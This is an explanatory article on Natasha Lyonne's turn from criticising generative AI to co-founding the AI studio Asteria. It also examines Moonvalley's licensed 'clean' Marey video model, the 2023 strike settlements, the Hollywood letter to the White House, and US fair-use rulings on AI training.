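# Natasha Lyonne on "Ethical" Generative AI and Artists' Rights in Film

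## How did Natasha Lyonne go from warning about AI to co-founding an AI film studio?

Natasha Lyonne (born 1979) is an American actress, writer, director and producer. She has worked on screen since early childhood and reached a wide audience playing a prison inmate in the Netflix series *Orange Is the New Black* (2013–19). She then co-created and starred in *Russian Doll* (2019–22), a Netflix comedy-drama about a woman in a time loop, and also wrote for the show and directed episodes. From 2023 to 2025 she played the lead in the detective series *Poker Face*. She also runs Animal Pictures, a production company she founded with the comedian Maya Rudolph, so she hires film workers as well as being one.

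In 2023, the year Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, Lyonne warned in speeches and interviews that artificial intelligence would deprive artists of pay and control over their own work. By the spring of 2025, she had co-founded Asteria, a film and animation studio that works with AI tools, and was preparing to use them in directing a feature film, *Uncanny Valley*. She still accuses AI companies of robbing artists, but she also has a business interest in a video model that its makers call "clean", by which they mean that they trained it only on material they own or have licensed. Some people saw this as plain hypocrisy, and one comment in TheWrap's *AI Is Still a Dirty Word in Hollywood* accused her of striking for protection from AI and then using it herself. Her 2023 statements support that charge less than one might expect, but they don't refute it.

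### How AI video uses other people's work

A generative video model is an AI system that produces new video from a written description, a picture or some other instruction. Its developers train it on a very large number of existing clips, usually with captions. In the most common method, they add random visual noise to each clip, have the model predict what to remove, and adjust the model to reduce its errors. After enough training, the model can start with pure noise and remove it step by step to produce footage that fits a new description. The clips and captions used for training are called the training data, and much of the dispute over AI in film is about where this data comes from.

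Many developers get their training data by scraping, which means copying material from the internet in bulk, usually without asking or paying the people who made it. In the United States, they often defend this as fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. The alternative is to license the data by getting the rights holder's permission, usually for a fee. The rights holder may be a studio or a footage library rather than the person who shot the film.

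Actors and writers also have a stake in residuals, the payments they receive when their work is shown again. If a studio could reuse a digital copy forever without paying again, performers would no longer earn income from the continued use of their performances.

### What Lyonne said in 2023

In April 2023, Lyonne gave a toast at the gala for TIME's annual list of influential people, which included her that year. She recited platitudes about making an impact, then revealed that she had asked ChatGPT to write them. TIME (2023) reported that she went on to stress the dangers of AI and the urgent need to regulate it, and mocked the chatbot for its lack of obscure references. By June, according to Backstage's *How Natasha Lyonne Is ‘Fighting the Good Fight’*, she was thinking about generative AI "almost at all times" and was amazed that it wasn't everyone's main topic of conversation. She was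 talking to the magazine about an episode of *Poker Face* that she had directed and co-written as a tribute to handmade visual effects.

The Writers Guild of America went on strike in May, and SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, followed in July. Both wanted better pay from streaming and limits on AI. SYFY's *Poker Face's Natasha Lyonne Says She's Brushing Up on Old Columbo Speeches* records that Lyonne spoke to the trade site Deadline in July, in the week of the Emmy nominations. The A.V. Club's *Natasha Lyonne wants to pioneer ethical AI with feature directorial debut* quotes some of her remarks on AI. She feared that it would "completely collapse" artists' ability to get their work out, and she compared it to "the dark arts". She also acknowledged that it was potentially cheaper and "a tool that we can use", but she refused to let people who only wanted to make things faster and at lower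 cost decide how to use it.

Lyonne said the most about her concerns in an interview with the British film magazine *Sight and Sound*, *We need to proceed with great caution* (Lees, 2023), which covered the strike, AI imitations and her own likeness. She was most upset by the idea that a studio might pay a background actor $700 and then use the person's image in perpetuity, which she called "so dark and so mean". The $700 figure is her own. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, describes the studios' proposal as half a day's pay for a scan that they could then use for any purpose, including training generative AI. Half a day's pay for a background actor would almost certainly be less than $700. In both accounts, the actor would get one payment and the studio would get unlimited use.

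Lyonne connected this to residuals. She told Lees that she had survived only because of them in the years when she could not get acting work, and she wondered whether the studios were counting on artists being desperate enough to work for nothing.

Lyonne took a harder line on the AI-made spoofs of director Wes Anderson's style that were circulating that year. She thought they robbed him of a way of seeing that had taken him a lifetime to develop, and said they should not be legal, certainly not without "a very serious payday" for him. American copyright law doesn't give him that protection, because it covers particular works and leaves a director's general style free for anyone to imitate. Licensing the training data wouldn't protect him either, since a model that was never trained on an Anderson film can still produce symmetrical pastel compositions without anyone owing him anything.

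She was much more relaxed about her own likeness. If Jordan Peele, the director of *Get Out*, wanted to build a 3D model of her for his next film and offered a fee, she would say yes. She would decide case by case, and she trusted him. She would not sign if the same contract gave Universal Pictures the right to use her likeness in any situation forever, letting someone in 2090 put her face on anything.

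Lees also asked whether AI might help Animal Pictures. "I can't really picture that scenario yet," she answered, then spoke about the need for rules to stop technology companies from becoming monopolies. Yet earlier in the conversation she had predicted that audiences would get used to fully synthetic characters, as they had to Pixar's three-dimensional animation, and had said that things were already past the point of no return. As evidence, she said that 65 per cent of an Instagram feed consists of AI images, but gave no source. So in 2023 she already thought AI in film was more or less unavoidable, but had no plans to use it herself. Those positions were hard to reconcile, and she abandoned the second within a year.

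### What the strikes settled

The writers' agreement of September 2023 barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work and from requiring writers to use AI. The actors' strike lasted 118 days, by SAG-AFTRA's count, and 78 per cent of those voting ratified their contract in December. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*, time spent on a scan counts as work, and a background actor who comes in only for scanning earns a full day's pay. A production that uses a background actor's replica to play a principal character must pay for the days the actor would have worked in person, plus residuals (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023), rather than a single fee for perpetual use.

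The deal did not remove the pressure that Lyonne had described. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA told its members that producers can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a scan. The union added that producers had always been able to do so and now at least had to give notice. Shaan Sharma, a union board member who voted against the deal, told the Los Angeles Times that consent given when an actor is being hired is "coercion".

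The contracts also bound only the studios, a limit that matters for what Lyonne did next. The companies that were scraping films to train video models had signed no contract, and a union could not strike against them.

### From adviser to co-founder

In May 2024, eight months after the *Sight and Sound* issue, Lyonne became an adviser to Late Night Labs, a new Los Angeles company whose three founders were using generative AI in their creative work. They hoped to give artists "tangible ownership" of what they made with it, according to RightsTech's *Filmmakers Launch AI Studio Late Night Labs* (2024). Lyonne said at the time, in a statement quoted by The A.V. Club, that AI was "already ubiquitous" and that it was "better for us as artists to help shape this revolution" than to be at its mercy.

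A year later, she explained her interest in AI to Lila Shapiro for the New York Magazine feature *Everyone Is Already Using AI (And Hiding It)* (June 2025). In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, independence attracts her to AI more than speed or scale does. She pictured independent filmmakers using the tools to take authorship back from the studios and make films without the concessions they now make to raise money.

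Lyonne gave these reasons when she already had a studio to promote, so they deserve some caution. But her May 2024 remark that AI was already everywhere has outside support. Late in 2024, *A Wannabe ‘Pixar of AI’ is Signing Up Stars* (Cullins) quoted an unnamed talent lawyer: "The same people who are terrified of AI are using it." Lyonne has given more than one starting point for her interest in technology. In *Natasha Lyonne Wants Entertainment to Embrace the Unknown* (LeSavage, 2025), it is Bill Bryson's popular science book *A Short History of Nearly Everything*, and in *Natasha Lyonne says Tilly Norwood is a ‘fear tactic’* (Hinchliffe, 2025), it is the making of *Russian Doll*. Her wish for independence comes closer than either to explaining why she co-founded a company.

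XTR, a documentary studio run by the producer Bryn Mooser, bought Late Night Labs in September 2024 and used its technology to launch Asteria. Alexa, in *XTR Acquires AI Animation Studio Late Night Labs*, describes Asteria as a holding company for animation, fiction and documentary work. Cullins reported that it had 30 employees and funding from the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and that Mooser was aiming for projects that cost less than $10 million each, with a share of the profits for the artists. At that stage the studio was using tools trained on the artists' own work for tasks such as trying out visual concepts or turning storyboards into animatics, which are rough moving versions of scenes. On 17 December 2024, Asteria partnered with the AI research company Moonvalley on a "clean" tool for filmmakers, Tracy (2024) reported in *Bryn Mooser’s Asteria, research firm Moonvalley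 unveil “clean” AI tool for filmmakers*. The partnership produced a video model called Marey.

Sources disagree about when Lyonne co-founded Asteria. Fortune (2025) says 2022, and The A.V. Club says autumn 2024. If 2022 is right, she already had an AI studio when she told *Sight and Sound* that she couldn't picture using AI at her production company, and her 2023 warnings would look much less candid.

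Reports from the time suggest that Asteria was founded in 2024. Tracy, writing in December of that year, calls the studio "recently launched" and credits Mooser with the launch. Alexa calls Mooser a co-founder and quotes Benjamin Michel of Late Night Labs on joining him to launch the company, but does not mention Lyonne. Cullins lists her among the artists with projects at Asteria and quotes an email in which she is glad "to have found partners", which sounds more like someone joining a company than founding one. Fortune does not explain its 2022 date, which perhaps refers to early conversations or a forerunner of the company. Most likely, Asteria began in September 2024, Lyonne came to it through Late Night Labs or Mooser, and she took the title of co-founder around then or in the following months. None of these accounts gives the size of her stake or the date she acquired it.

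### Consent and pay stayed, abstention went

By 2025 Lyonne was giving two kinds of reason for being in the business. She told LeSavage that Asteria was about "putting the artists first" and finding a way to avoid job displacement. The other reason was the independence she described to Shapiro. In the passage that Willison reproduced, she also says that she has no ambition to run a technology company and objects to technologists deciding what becomes of film. She wanted an equivalent of Dogme 95 for AI before the industry settled on other habits. Dogme 95 was a Danish movement of the 1990s that stripped film-making of most of its technology.

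She could have said almost all of this to Deadline in 2023, when she also complained about who gets to decide. Her view of consent and payment has hardly changed either. In December 2025 she told a Fortune conference that AI companies should not "rob freely" in the name of speed or competition with China (Gerut, 2025, *Actress Natasha Lyonne dropped out of NYU and watched movies instead*). This extends her complaint about the Wes Anderson spoofs to the whole AI industry.

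Lyonne gave up avoiding AI. "I fully went down the rabbit hole with you all," she told technology leaders at a TIME dinner in 2025, in a speech carried by TheWrap's *Natasha Lyonne Calls on Tech Leaders to 'Responsibly Reassess' Regulation*. She had also come to doubt that anyone avoids it entirely. She told the Fortune audience that a musician may make an album without AI, but the marketing department used it. Yet according to Fortune, by December 2025 she had still not used AI to help make a film or a series, and Asteria had used it in smaller ways, for renderings and other details.

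Two things are harder to reconcile with her 2023 warnings, and the first is money. Lyonne had feared people who wanted films made faster and cheaper, and at the 2025 conference she still attributed the push to replace screenwriters to cost-cutting. Asteria's appeal to film-makers also depends on low costs. Lyonne wrote to Cullins that the savings let outsiders make films that once needed approval from a few gatekeepers. That may well happen, but a tool that lets a small crew do the work of a large one is just as useful to a studio that wants a smaller crew.

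The other difficulty is the kind of consent involved. In the Jordan Peele example, she agreed to one film by a director she trusted, but refused to let a studio use her image however it liked. A licence to train a general video model can look more like the deal she refused. The rights holder is paid, the footage is used for training, and customers the people on screen have never met can then use the model to make their own films.

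## What does a "clean" video model mean, and can the claim be checked?

Whether Marey was closer to the Jordan Peele deal or the Universal one depends on whose footage it was trained on and what those people had agreed to. Moonvalley has made only part of this information public.

### How Moonvalley made Marey

Naeem Talukdar founded Moonvalley with Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski, who had both researched video generation at Google DeepMind. According to TechCrunch's *Moonvalley wants to build more ethical video models*, the company first offered a generator for anime and fantasy clips and released two test models before changing course. By late 2024 Talukdar was betting that trust would set a video company apart, and Moonvalley was promising to use only licensed data from owners who had "opted in", meaning they had agreed before anyone used their work.

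The company launched Marey in March 2025 and named it after Étienne-Jules Marey, a French pioneer of motion photography. Moonvalley's *Introducing Marey, the Most Powerful AI Video Model* describes it as "100% trained on owned or fully licensed source data". The owned data is probably documentary film from XTR, which by then belonged to Asteria. ETCentric's *Moonvalley and Asteria Unveil Cinematic GenVid Model Marey* mentions XTR's large library right after the claim about training data, but doesn't state that the library was used to train Marey.

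There is more evidence about the licensed part. In late 2024, TechCrunch reported that unnamed partners arranged the licences, packaged the videos into datasets and sold them to Moonvalley. A few months later, VentureBeat described direct relationships with creators instead. Moonvalley may have switched methods or used both. The difference matters because a company that buys from a broker relies on the broker for proof that the filmmaker agreed.

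Bloomberg Law's *YouTubers Are Selling Their Unused Video Footage to AI Companies* (2025) lists Moonvalley, along with OpenAI and Google, among the buyers of footage that online creators had shot but never posted. AI companies were paying $1 to $4 a minute. According to The Decoder, the contracts barred the buyers from making digital copies of the creators or reproducing exact scenes. These terms are fairly good for the field, and the sellers knew what they were selling. But Moonvalley later said that it had trained Marey "never on user-generated content", which is hard to reconcile with buying from YouTubers unless the phrase covers only videos already posted.

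Talukdar told VentureBeat that Moonvalley generally paid creators by the length of their footage, under fixed-term licences of, for example, four or 12 months. Creators could earn more if the company kept using their content, but it isn't clear what counts as continued use. A trained model can produce video without the original clips, so customers could still benefit from what it learned from a filmmaker's footage after the licence lapses. TechCrunch reported that Moonvalley also planned to let creators request the removal of their content. The company can easily delete a clip from a dataset, but removing its influence from a finished model usually means retraining the model.

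### What customers got

The Marey that went on sale in July 2025 did less than VentureBeat had described in March. VentureBeat had reported that it could generate 30-second sequences in a single pass and edit the foreground, middle ground and background separately. The July version made clips of up to five seconds, in 1080p at 24 frames per second. Moonvalley listed controls for the camera and for the path of a moving object, along with tools for copying a motion or pose into a new scene and changing one element of a shot without regenerating the rest. Its announcement did not mention editing separate layers. Subscriptions cost from $14.99 a month for 100 credits to $149.99 for 1,000.

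The five-second clips were in line with the industry standard at the time, according to *Moonvalley’s ‘ethical’ AI video model for filmmakers is now publicly available*. Companies that trained on scraped video were selling clips of about the same length, so the short length doesn't show that there was a shortage of licensed footage.

Moonvalley had intended to offer users an indemnity, a promise to cover them if someone sues over copyright, but in March 2025 a spokesperson told VentureBeat that its indemnity covered only the contractors who collected its data. Adobe, which also marketed its Firefly video model as fully licensed, did offer indemnity to business customers. A young company may not have been able to afford the risk, so this is little reason to doubt Moonvalley's claims about its data. Still, Moonvalley was selling Marey partly on "legal confidence" while its customers apparently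 bore the legal risk at that stage.

Moonvalley raised $70 million in its first large round and then another $84 million. The total of $154 million was a lot for a company of its age. The later investors included Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and directors, and the venture arm of Comcast, which owns Universal Pictures.

### What "clean" can mean

"Clean" has no agreed definition, and journalists have misread it. Futurism reported that Moonvalley claimed to have trained Marey entirely on public domain films, which would have required nobody's permission. Moonvalley actually claims to have permission from rights holders. People who hear "clean" or "ethical" may also assume that the artists personally agreed, that they were paid, or that someone independent has checked. A model can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

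Suppose a camera operator uploaded a shot of a beach to a stock agency in 2015, under terms that let the agency license it for almost any purpose. If those terms cover AI training, the agency can give permission without asking her. She agreed to them long before she could have known about this use. PetaPixel's *Moonvalley Releases Marey, an ‘Ethical’ AI Video Tool Built for Pro Filmmakers* (2025) raises this objection about licensed data in general. Whether she earns anything depends on the agency. Adobe trained the first commercial Firefly model partly on its contributors' stock images and runs a bonus scheme for them, though VentureBeat noted that some contributors were dismayed by the training. Moonvalley hasn't said whether Marey's data includes clips like hers. Its description of the data would allow them, and the "owner" who opted in could be the agency.

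A documentary is a harder case because the people on screen have an interest too. Crew members usually hand over their rights as part of the job, and subjects sign a release, often unpaid, that may cover future media. The production company can then license the film for training, and the permission may well be valid. But someone who let a crew film the worst year of her life agreed to have her story told, and her release doesn't show whether she would accept a model learning from her face and movements. If XTR's films did go into Marey, the company giving permission was also on the same side as the company asking for it, since XTR belonged to Asteria, which had helped to make the model, and nobody was bargaining for the crew or the subjects.

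### Sixty drawings and the model beneath them

Consent is clearest when an artist makes work specifically for a model. Asteria's main example is *A Love Letter to LA*, an animated short with music by the singer Cuco, which Paul Trillo directed for a Microsoft arts programme. The Verge's *Hollywood's pivot to AI video has a prompting problem* reports that the artist Paul Flores drew 60 original illustrations, which the studio used to train a custom model that could produce new images in his style. Artists then turned some of these into three-dimensional models for the film's fictional town. The credits on Motionographer's *Paul Trillo* page list Flores as the original artist, in a team of more than 20 that also included 2D animators, visual effects artists and two people who trained the models.

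One of the two, Timothy Bielec, writes that they worked with Flores's "active participation and collaboration" (Bielec, in *Cuco — A Love Letter to LA*). So Flores owned the style, knew the purpose and took part, which is about as much consent as anyone could ask for. The published accounts don't disclose his fee or whether Asteria may reuse the custom model on another project. Bielec worked on the film, so his account is first-hand but isn't independent verification either.

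But 60 drawings are too few to train an image model from scratch. Bielec and Microsoft's *New experiments in art & AI* both identify the custom model as a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to an already trained model. A neural network stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. To make a LoRA, developers leave each original grid *W* unchanged and train two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, so that the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, the add-on needs only 16,000. A few dozen drawings can be enough to train it because the base model can already produce streets, cars and faces, and the add-on adjusts their style to match Flores's drawings.

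Most of what the system could do therefore came from the base model, and the sources disagree on which model that was. The Verge says Asteria trained its own model, Marey, on the drawings. Microsoft says the projects in its programme used Microsoft Copilot and open-source AI tools, and Marey was not open source. Bielec doesn't name the base model. He mentions ComfyUI, a program for linking AI models together, but that doesn't rule out Marey, which later became available through ComfyUI too.

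An open image model seems more likely to have been the base. Asteria was already using tools trained on artists' own work in late 2024, when Moonvalley had no finished video model, so it had a way to do this without Marey. The Verge may have attributed the studio's later method to an earlier film. This is only an inference, but it affects whether the word "clean" applies. Several popular open image models, including Stable Diffusion, were trained on pictures that their developers had scraped from the web. If the base was one of these, it was trained on the work of a vast number of artists who had not agreed to it, even though Flores agreed to everything that was done with his drawings. If the base was Marey, the answer depends on the footage Moonvalley used to train it.

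### Why outsiders can't check

Moonvalley has declined to disclose its data sources, calling them confidential. The main objection to its claim is that the company asks people to trust it because of data that only it can see.

Moonvalley had an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy. It was competing for footage with OpenAI and Google, and a list of its suppliers and prices would have helped them. Brokers and filmmakers may also have wanted their contracts kept confidential. But Moonvalley could have protected all of that and still published how many hours of footage it used, what share came from XTR, from brokers and from individual creators, and what a standard licence allowed. That information would have given filmmakers most of what they needed to know without revealing much to rivals.

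Marey also doesn't seem to have any outside certification. The obvious candidate to provide it was Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI models whose developers have obtained consent for their training data, but no certificate for Marey has come to light. A certificate would help show that the developers had permission to use the training data, but it wouldn't necessarily show that a camera operator or a documentary subject had agreed.

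Testing the finished model wouldn't replace an audit. It would be suspicious if Marey produced a recognisable Disney character on request, but a model that doesn't may still have learned from scraped video. An auditor would need the contracts, the list of files and the records of the training runs. She would also need to check any other models Marey relies on. Video models usually depend on other models to caption the training clips and interpret the user's instructions, and developers have often trained those on text and images from the web. Moonvalley's two launch announcements don't cover this, and its phrase "source data" could exclude these models.

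None of this is evidence that Moonvalley lied. Reports that it was paying creators support its account, and it had a business reason to keep scraped material out of a product for cautious film studios. It is reasonable to believe it licensed a lot of footage, but the claim that every clip was owned or licensed still rests on the company's word.

### What became of Marey

Marey was on public sale for less than nine months. Moonvalley announced in early 2026 that it was ending its subscriptions to focus on large companies and film studios, and automatic renewals stopped on 23 March. Adobe also offered Marey in its own products. Adobe's *Generative AI model retirement* lists the model as deprecated from 11 June, meaning Adobe was phasing it out.

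Reka (2026), an AI lab in San Francisco, announced its merger with Moonvalley on a press wire the same day. It was an all-share deal, according to DigitalToday's summary of an earlier report by The Information. The combined team would work on "physical AI", meaning systems that perceive, simulate and act in the real world. Reka says the uses range from autonomous defence and robots to wearable devices and media. Malinowski and Bińkowski joined its research leadership. The announcement doesn't mention Marey, Asteria or licensed footage.

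The public can no longer subscribe to Marey. Moonvalley was still inviting studios to apply for access when it closed subscriptions, but it is unclear whether Reka honours such arrangements. Reka has a newer model that generates video, which *Rho-1* (2026) describes as "trained from scratch", so it is probably not Marey under another name.

The merger also raises a question about consent that Moonvalley's label never covered. A filmmaker might gladly license footage for a tool that helps other filmmakers but object to its use in a model for robots or defence. There is no evidence that Reka has used the footage this way. But only the parties have seen the contracts that determine whether it could, and the filmmakers had no obvious say in who bought the company.

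Asteria was still operating in August 2026, when NBC News' *Production studio in Southern California embraces AI* (2026) reported from its studio in Silver Lake, Los Angeles. Mooser described using AI to fill out crowds, extend shots, remove unwanted objects and draw the frames between an animator's key poses. The studio still described itself as "powered by the first clean and ethical AI model", though it isn't obvious which model that was two months after the merger.

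It isn't clear who owns the studio either. In July 2025 Moonvalley called Asteria its own studio, and The Cinematography Podcast said the two had recently merged. If so, Asteria might have passed to Reka along with everything else. It is equally possible that Mooser and his partners separated it from Moonvalley first, which would explain why Reka left it out of the announcement. Neither company seems to have said which happened, so it is also unclear what happened to any stake Lyonne held.

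The end of Marey is a poor test of whether licensed models can be commercially viable, because companies with very different data policies were dropping video products in the same months. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing its Sora video app (AP, *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora*, 2026). Adobe's list of retired models includes versions from OpenAI, Google and Runway, though some were presumably replaced by newer ones. The Information, as summarized by DigitalToday, blamed the high cost of developing models and the difficulty of getting enough computing power, and added that copyright problems made survival harder for small video and image companies. Licensing was supposed to protect Moonvalley from those copyright problems.

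By a rough calculation, footage need not have been the biggest expense. At the rates Bloomberg reported, 100,000 hours would cost between $6 million and $24 million, a modest part of $154 million. Moonvalley hasn't published its actual total, which could be much larger, and under short licences it might have had to pay again every year or even every few months. Rivals that scraped their footage didn't pay for licences, though some may yet have to pay as a result of lawsuits.

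Without figures for Marey's revenue, nobody outside the company can tell whether customers were unwilling to pay for licensed data, preferred better models, or were too few to support a small lab. Adobe's Firefly has lasted longer, but Adobe already owned a stock library and had a large software business to fund the model. Moonvalley had to buy much of its footage and find customers at the same time.

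## What does Lyonne want for artists and workers, and how strong is her case?

Lyonne treated Marey as evidence for a broader argument about what AI companies owe artists. She argues that AI models get their value from people's work, so a company that uses the work without paying is robbing those people, and neither speed nor competition with China excuses it. In her view, a licensed model shows that the companies could pay, so the government has no good reason to loosen copyright law for them. She has never made the whole argument in one place. Its parts come from interviews, speeches and an open letter, and some are much stronger than others.

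### Is unpaid training robbery?

At Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference in December 2025, Lyonne talked about how many people it takes to make a film, from drivers to writers. Gerut reports that she said companies neglect all of them when they scrape content without permission or payment.

One counterargument comes from Cristóbal Valenzuela, co-founder of the AI video company Runway, who told New York Magazine that individual works are like "sand on a beach", too small and numerous to influence the result much. He is probably right about any single film. But a model trained on no films or other works would be useless, so the company owes something for the works as a whole, even if that means only a small payment for each one.

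The comparison with human learning is harder to answer. Lyonne dropped out of New York University and taught herself film by watching movies at Film Forum, a New York cinema. She needed no licence from their directors. OpenAI also described training as learning in 2025, when it asked the White House to preserve its models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material". The best reply is that a viewer who becomes a director makes only a handful of films over a career, while a model can produce clips for millions of customers, some of whom would otherwise have hired the people whose work trained it.

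In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether training a model on books is like teaching schoolchildren to write. William Alsup made the comparison, and Vince Chhabria rejected it a few days later because no schoolchild can turn out countless competing works. Chhabria's view seems better for video models too. But he makes the wrong depend on harm to artists' livelihoods, whereas "robbery" suggests that the taking is wrong even if nobody loses work.

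### Could the companies pay?

When Lyonne and Mooser were first discussing a studio, she asked him why they couldn't "just make a clean model". She told New York Magazine that it would solve "97 problems". OpenAI and other companies had long said that generative models need too much data to be built without scraping. Marey was her counterexample, and Fortune reported that in December 2025 she called having it "a pretty revolutionary act".

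If Moonvalley's unverified account of its data is true, Marey shows that a small company can build a working video model from licensed footage. The same method might not work for a large language model, which learns from the writing of millions of people, most of whom have never sold a licence. Mooser himself thought the attempt might have failed six months earlier, and said it was "still very expensive".

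Google raised a more practical problem, telling the White House that licensing would involve "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with data holders. This is a serious problem when the owners are scattered or unknown, but less so in film, where studios and footage libraries hold large catalogues and brokers sell footage in bulk. Google and OpenAI were themselves buying unused footage from YouTubers.

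OpenAI warned that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China if American models lost access to copyrighted material. Lyonne replied that competition with China doesn't entitle anyone to "rob freely". That is a moral objection, and it doesn't address the practical worry that Chinese companies may gain an advantage, however unfairly, if American companies have to pay and they don't. The signers of her open letter went further and denied that access to American films and music was a matter of national security. That was easier to believe in March 2025. Moonvalley has since merged into Reka, which lists autonomous defence among the uses of its technology, and video is a good source of data on how objects move.

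She could give a stronger answer by separating payment from consent. A strategic need might justify using people's work without asking, but it is a poor reason for not paying them. American law already makes this distinction for songs. Once a song is out, anyone may record a cover version without the songwriter's permission, as long as they pay a rate set under the law. A similar scheme for AI training would spare companies the negotiations and still pay rights holders. But artists couldn't refuse, and Lyonne wants consent as well as payment. The China argument weakens the case for consent much more than the case for payment.

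### The letter to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its upcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI and Google both argued that developers should be able to train on copyrighted material. Lyonne and Mooser led the effort to circulate a letter in reply among friends and colleagues over a weekend in March, according to MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws*. The deadline was midday that Saturday, so the group submitted the letter with the names it had and kept collecting more.

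More than 400 people signed the letter, according to TheWrap's *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars*, and The New York Sun's *Hollywood Hubris, and Hostility to President Trump, Undermine Tinseltown’s Plea* (2025) later put the total above 460. The signers included Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett, Guillermo del Toro and Ron Howard. CBS News described them as a group led by Lyonne, but it isn't clear who wrote the letter.

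The signers asked the administration to uphold existing copyright law and to refuse Google and OpenAI a "special government exemption". The version posted online, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, cites 2.3 million arts and entertainment jobs that pay $229 billion in wages a year. The signers say AI companies can get copyrighted material by negotiating licences, and so "simply doing what the law requires".

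But nobody knew whether the law did require it. OpenAI wanted to preserve an ability it thought it already had, and Google listed fair use among the rules it relied on, so both sides claimed to be defending existing law. A version of the letter quoted by CBS News also accused the two companies of wanting to remove "all legal protections and existing guardrails" on training. That exaggerated Google's position, because the exceptions Google described were for publicly available material.

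### Her commercial interest

More than 20 people on the posted list gave Asteria or Moonvalley as an affiliation, including Moonvalley's chief executive and chief scientist. Moonvalley had launched Marey that same month. A law forcing its competitors to buy licences would have raised their costs and made Marey look like a better deal. Mooser was open about this strategy. In *Sora 2 Shook Hollywood*, he told Barmack (2025) that "having a model that's commercially safe is our moat," meaning an advantage that keeps competitors out.

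Lyonne's complaint about the AI industry was also useful publicity for it. New York Magazine reported that one of the investors, Hemant Taneja, who runs General Catalyst, saw Asteria partly as public relations for AI and thought a clean model would help win people's trust.

Lyonne described her motive differently, telling The Wall Street Journal (2025), "My primary interest is that people get paid for their life's work." The newspaper reported in July on her efforts to get prominent people in Hollywood to sign the letter, and the quotation appears in Rutz's (2025) summary, *Left-leaning actress Natasha Lyonne leading efforts to lobby Trump admin*. Her record partly supports this account. She objected to unpaid imitation in 2023, apparently before she had any AI business, and the letter listed her as a member of Asteria. Most of the other signers had no visible connection with the company,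 although many earn money from copyrights.

Her financial interest is a good reason to check her factual claims, especially about how clean Marey was, but it has no bearing on whether artists deserve to be paid. Moonvalley has withdrawn Marey from public sale, which has probably reduced that interest, so anything she says in favour of licensing now would be harder to dismiss as marketing.

### What the government and the courts did

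The signers' worst fear was that the Action Plan would declare AI training fair use, according to No Film School's *400+ Hollywood Filmmakers Fight Back Against AI Copyright Rules*. The plan, released on 23 July 2025, left copyright alone, although President Trump said the same day that an AI programme couldn't succeed if developers had to pay for every article and book. Officials had already told the Journal that they were unsure whether to take sides. The letter may have encouraged that caution, but there is no direct evidence of this.

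This left the question to the courts. To decide whether a use is fair, American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. The AI cases have depended mainly on purpose and market effect. Developers say training is "transformative", meaning it uses the work for a new purpose. Rights holders say the resulting models compete with them.

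The first major rulings mostly favored AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion for the piracy. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to their market. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts of their cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

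Rights holders won the first appeal. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, and Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw. Ross had made a version of the China argument, telling the court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). Ross still lost, and the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case".

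The ruling is of limited help to filmmakers. Ross's tool didn't generate anything, and it competed directly with Westlaw, as Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out before the hearing. A video model makes new footage, so its developer has a better claim that its use is transformative. But headnotes involve little creativity, and copyright usually protects imaginative work like films more strongly.

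Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, thinks the decision should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). But authors are divided, and the Authors Alliance calls the ruling a "disservice to fair use" in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

The next important test is a group of cases that newspapers and authors have brought against OpenAI. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *AI and Copyrights* (2026) that training only extracts statistical patterns, and that making OpenAI pay for licences could delay or restrict AI development. The wider question was still open on 5 November 2026, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Lyonne and her co-signers may prove right about what the law requires,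 but they stated it as fact long before anyone could know.

### Who would get the money?

Even a complete victory in court might do little for many of the people Lyonne talks about, because licence fees go to whoever holds the rights. Lionsgate, the studio behind *The Hunger Games*, planned to let Runway train a custom model on films from its archive. Its vice-chairman, Michael Burns, told New York Magazine that he could then turn an action film into a PG-13 anime in three hours and sell it again. He accepted that he would have to pay the actors and others with a share in the rights, but a camera operator or set painter usually has no share.

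The licensing fees may also be too small to compensate artists for a "life's work". At the $1 to $4 a minute that AI companies were paying YouTubers, a two-hour film would bring in $120 to $480. A studio feature would presumably cost more to license, but even at 100 times those rates the fee would be at most $48,000, split among everyone with a claim.

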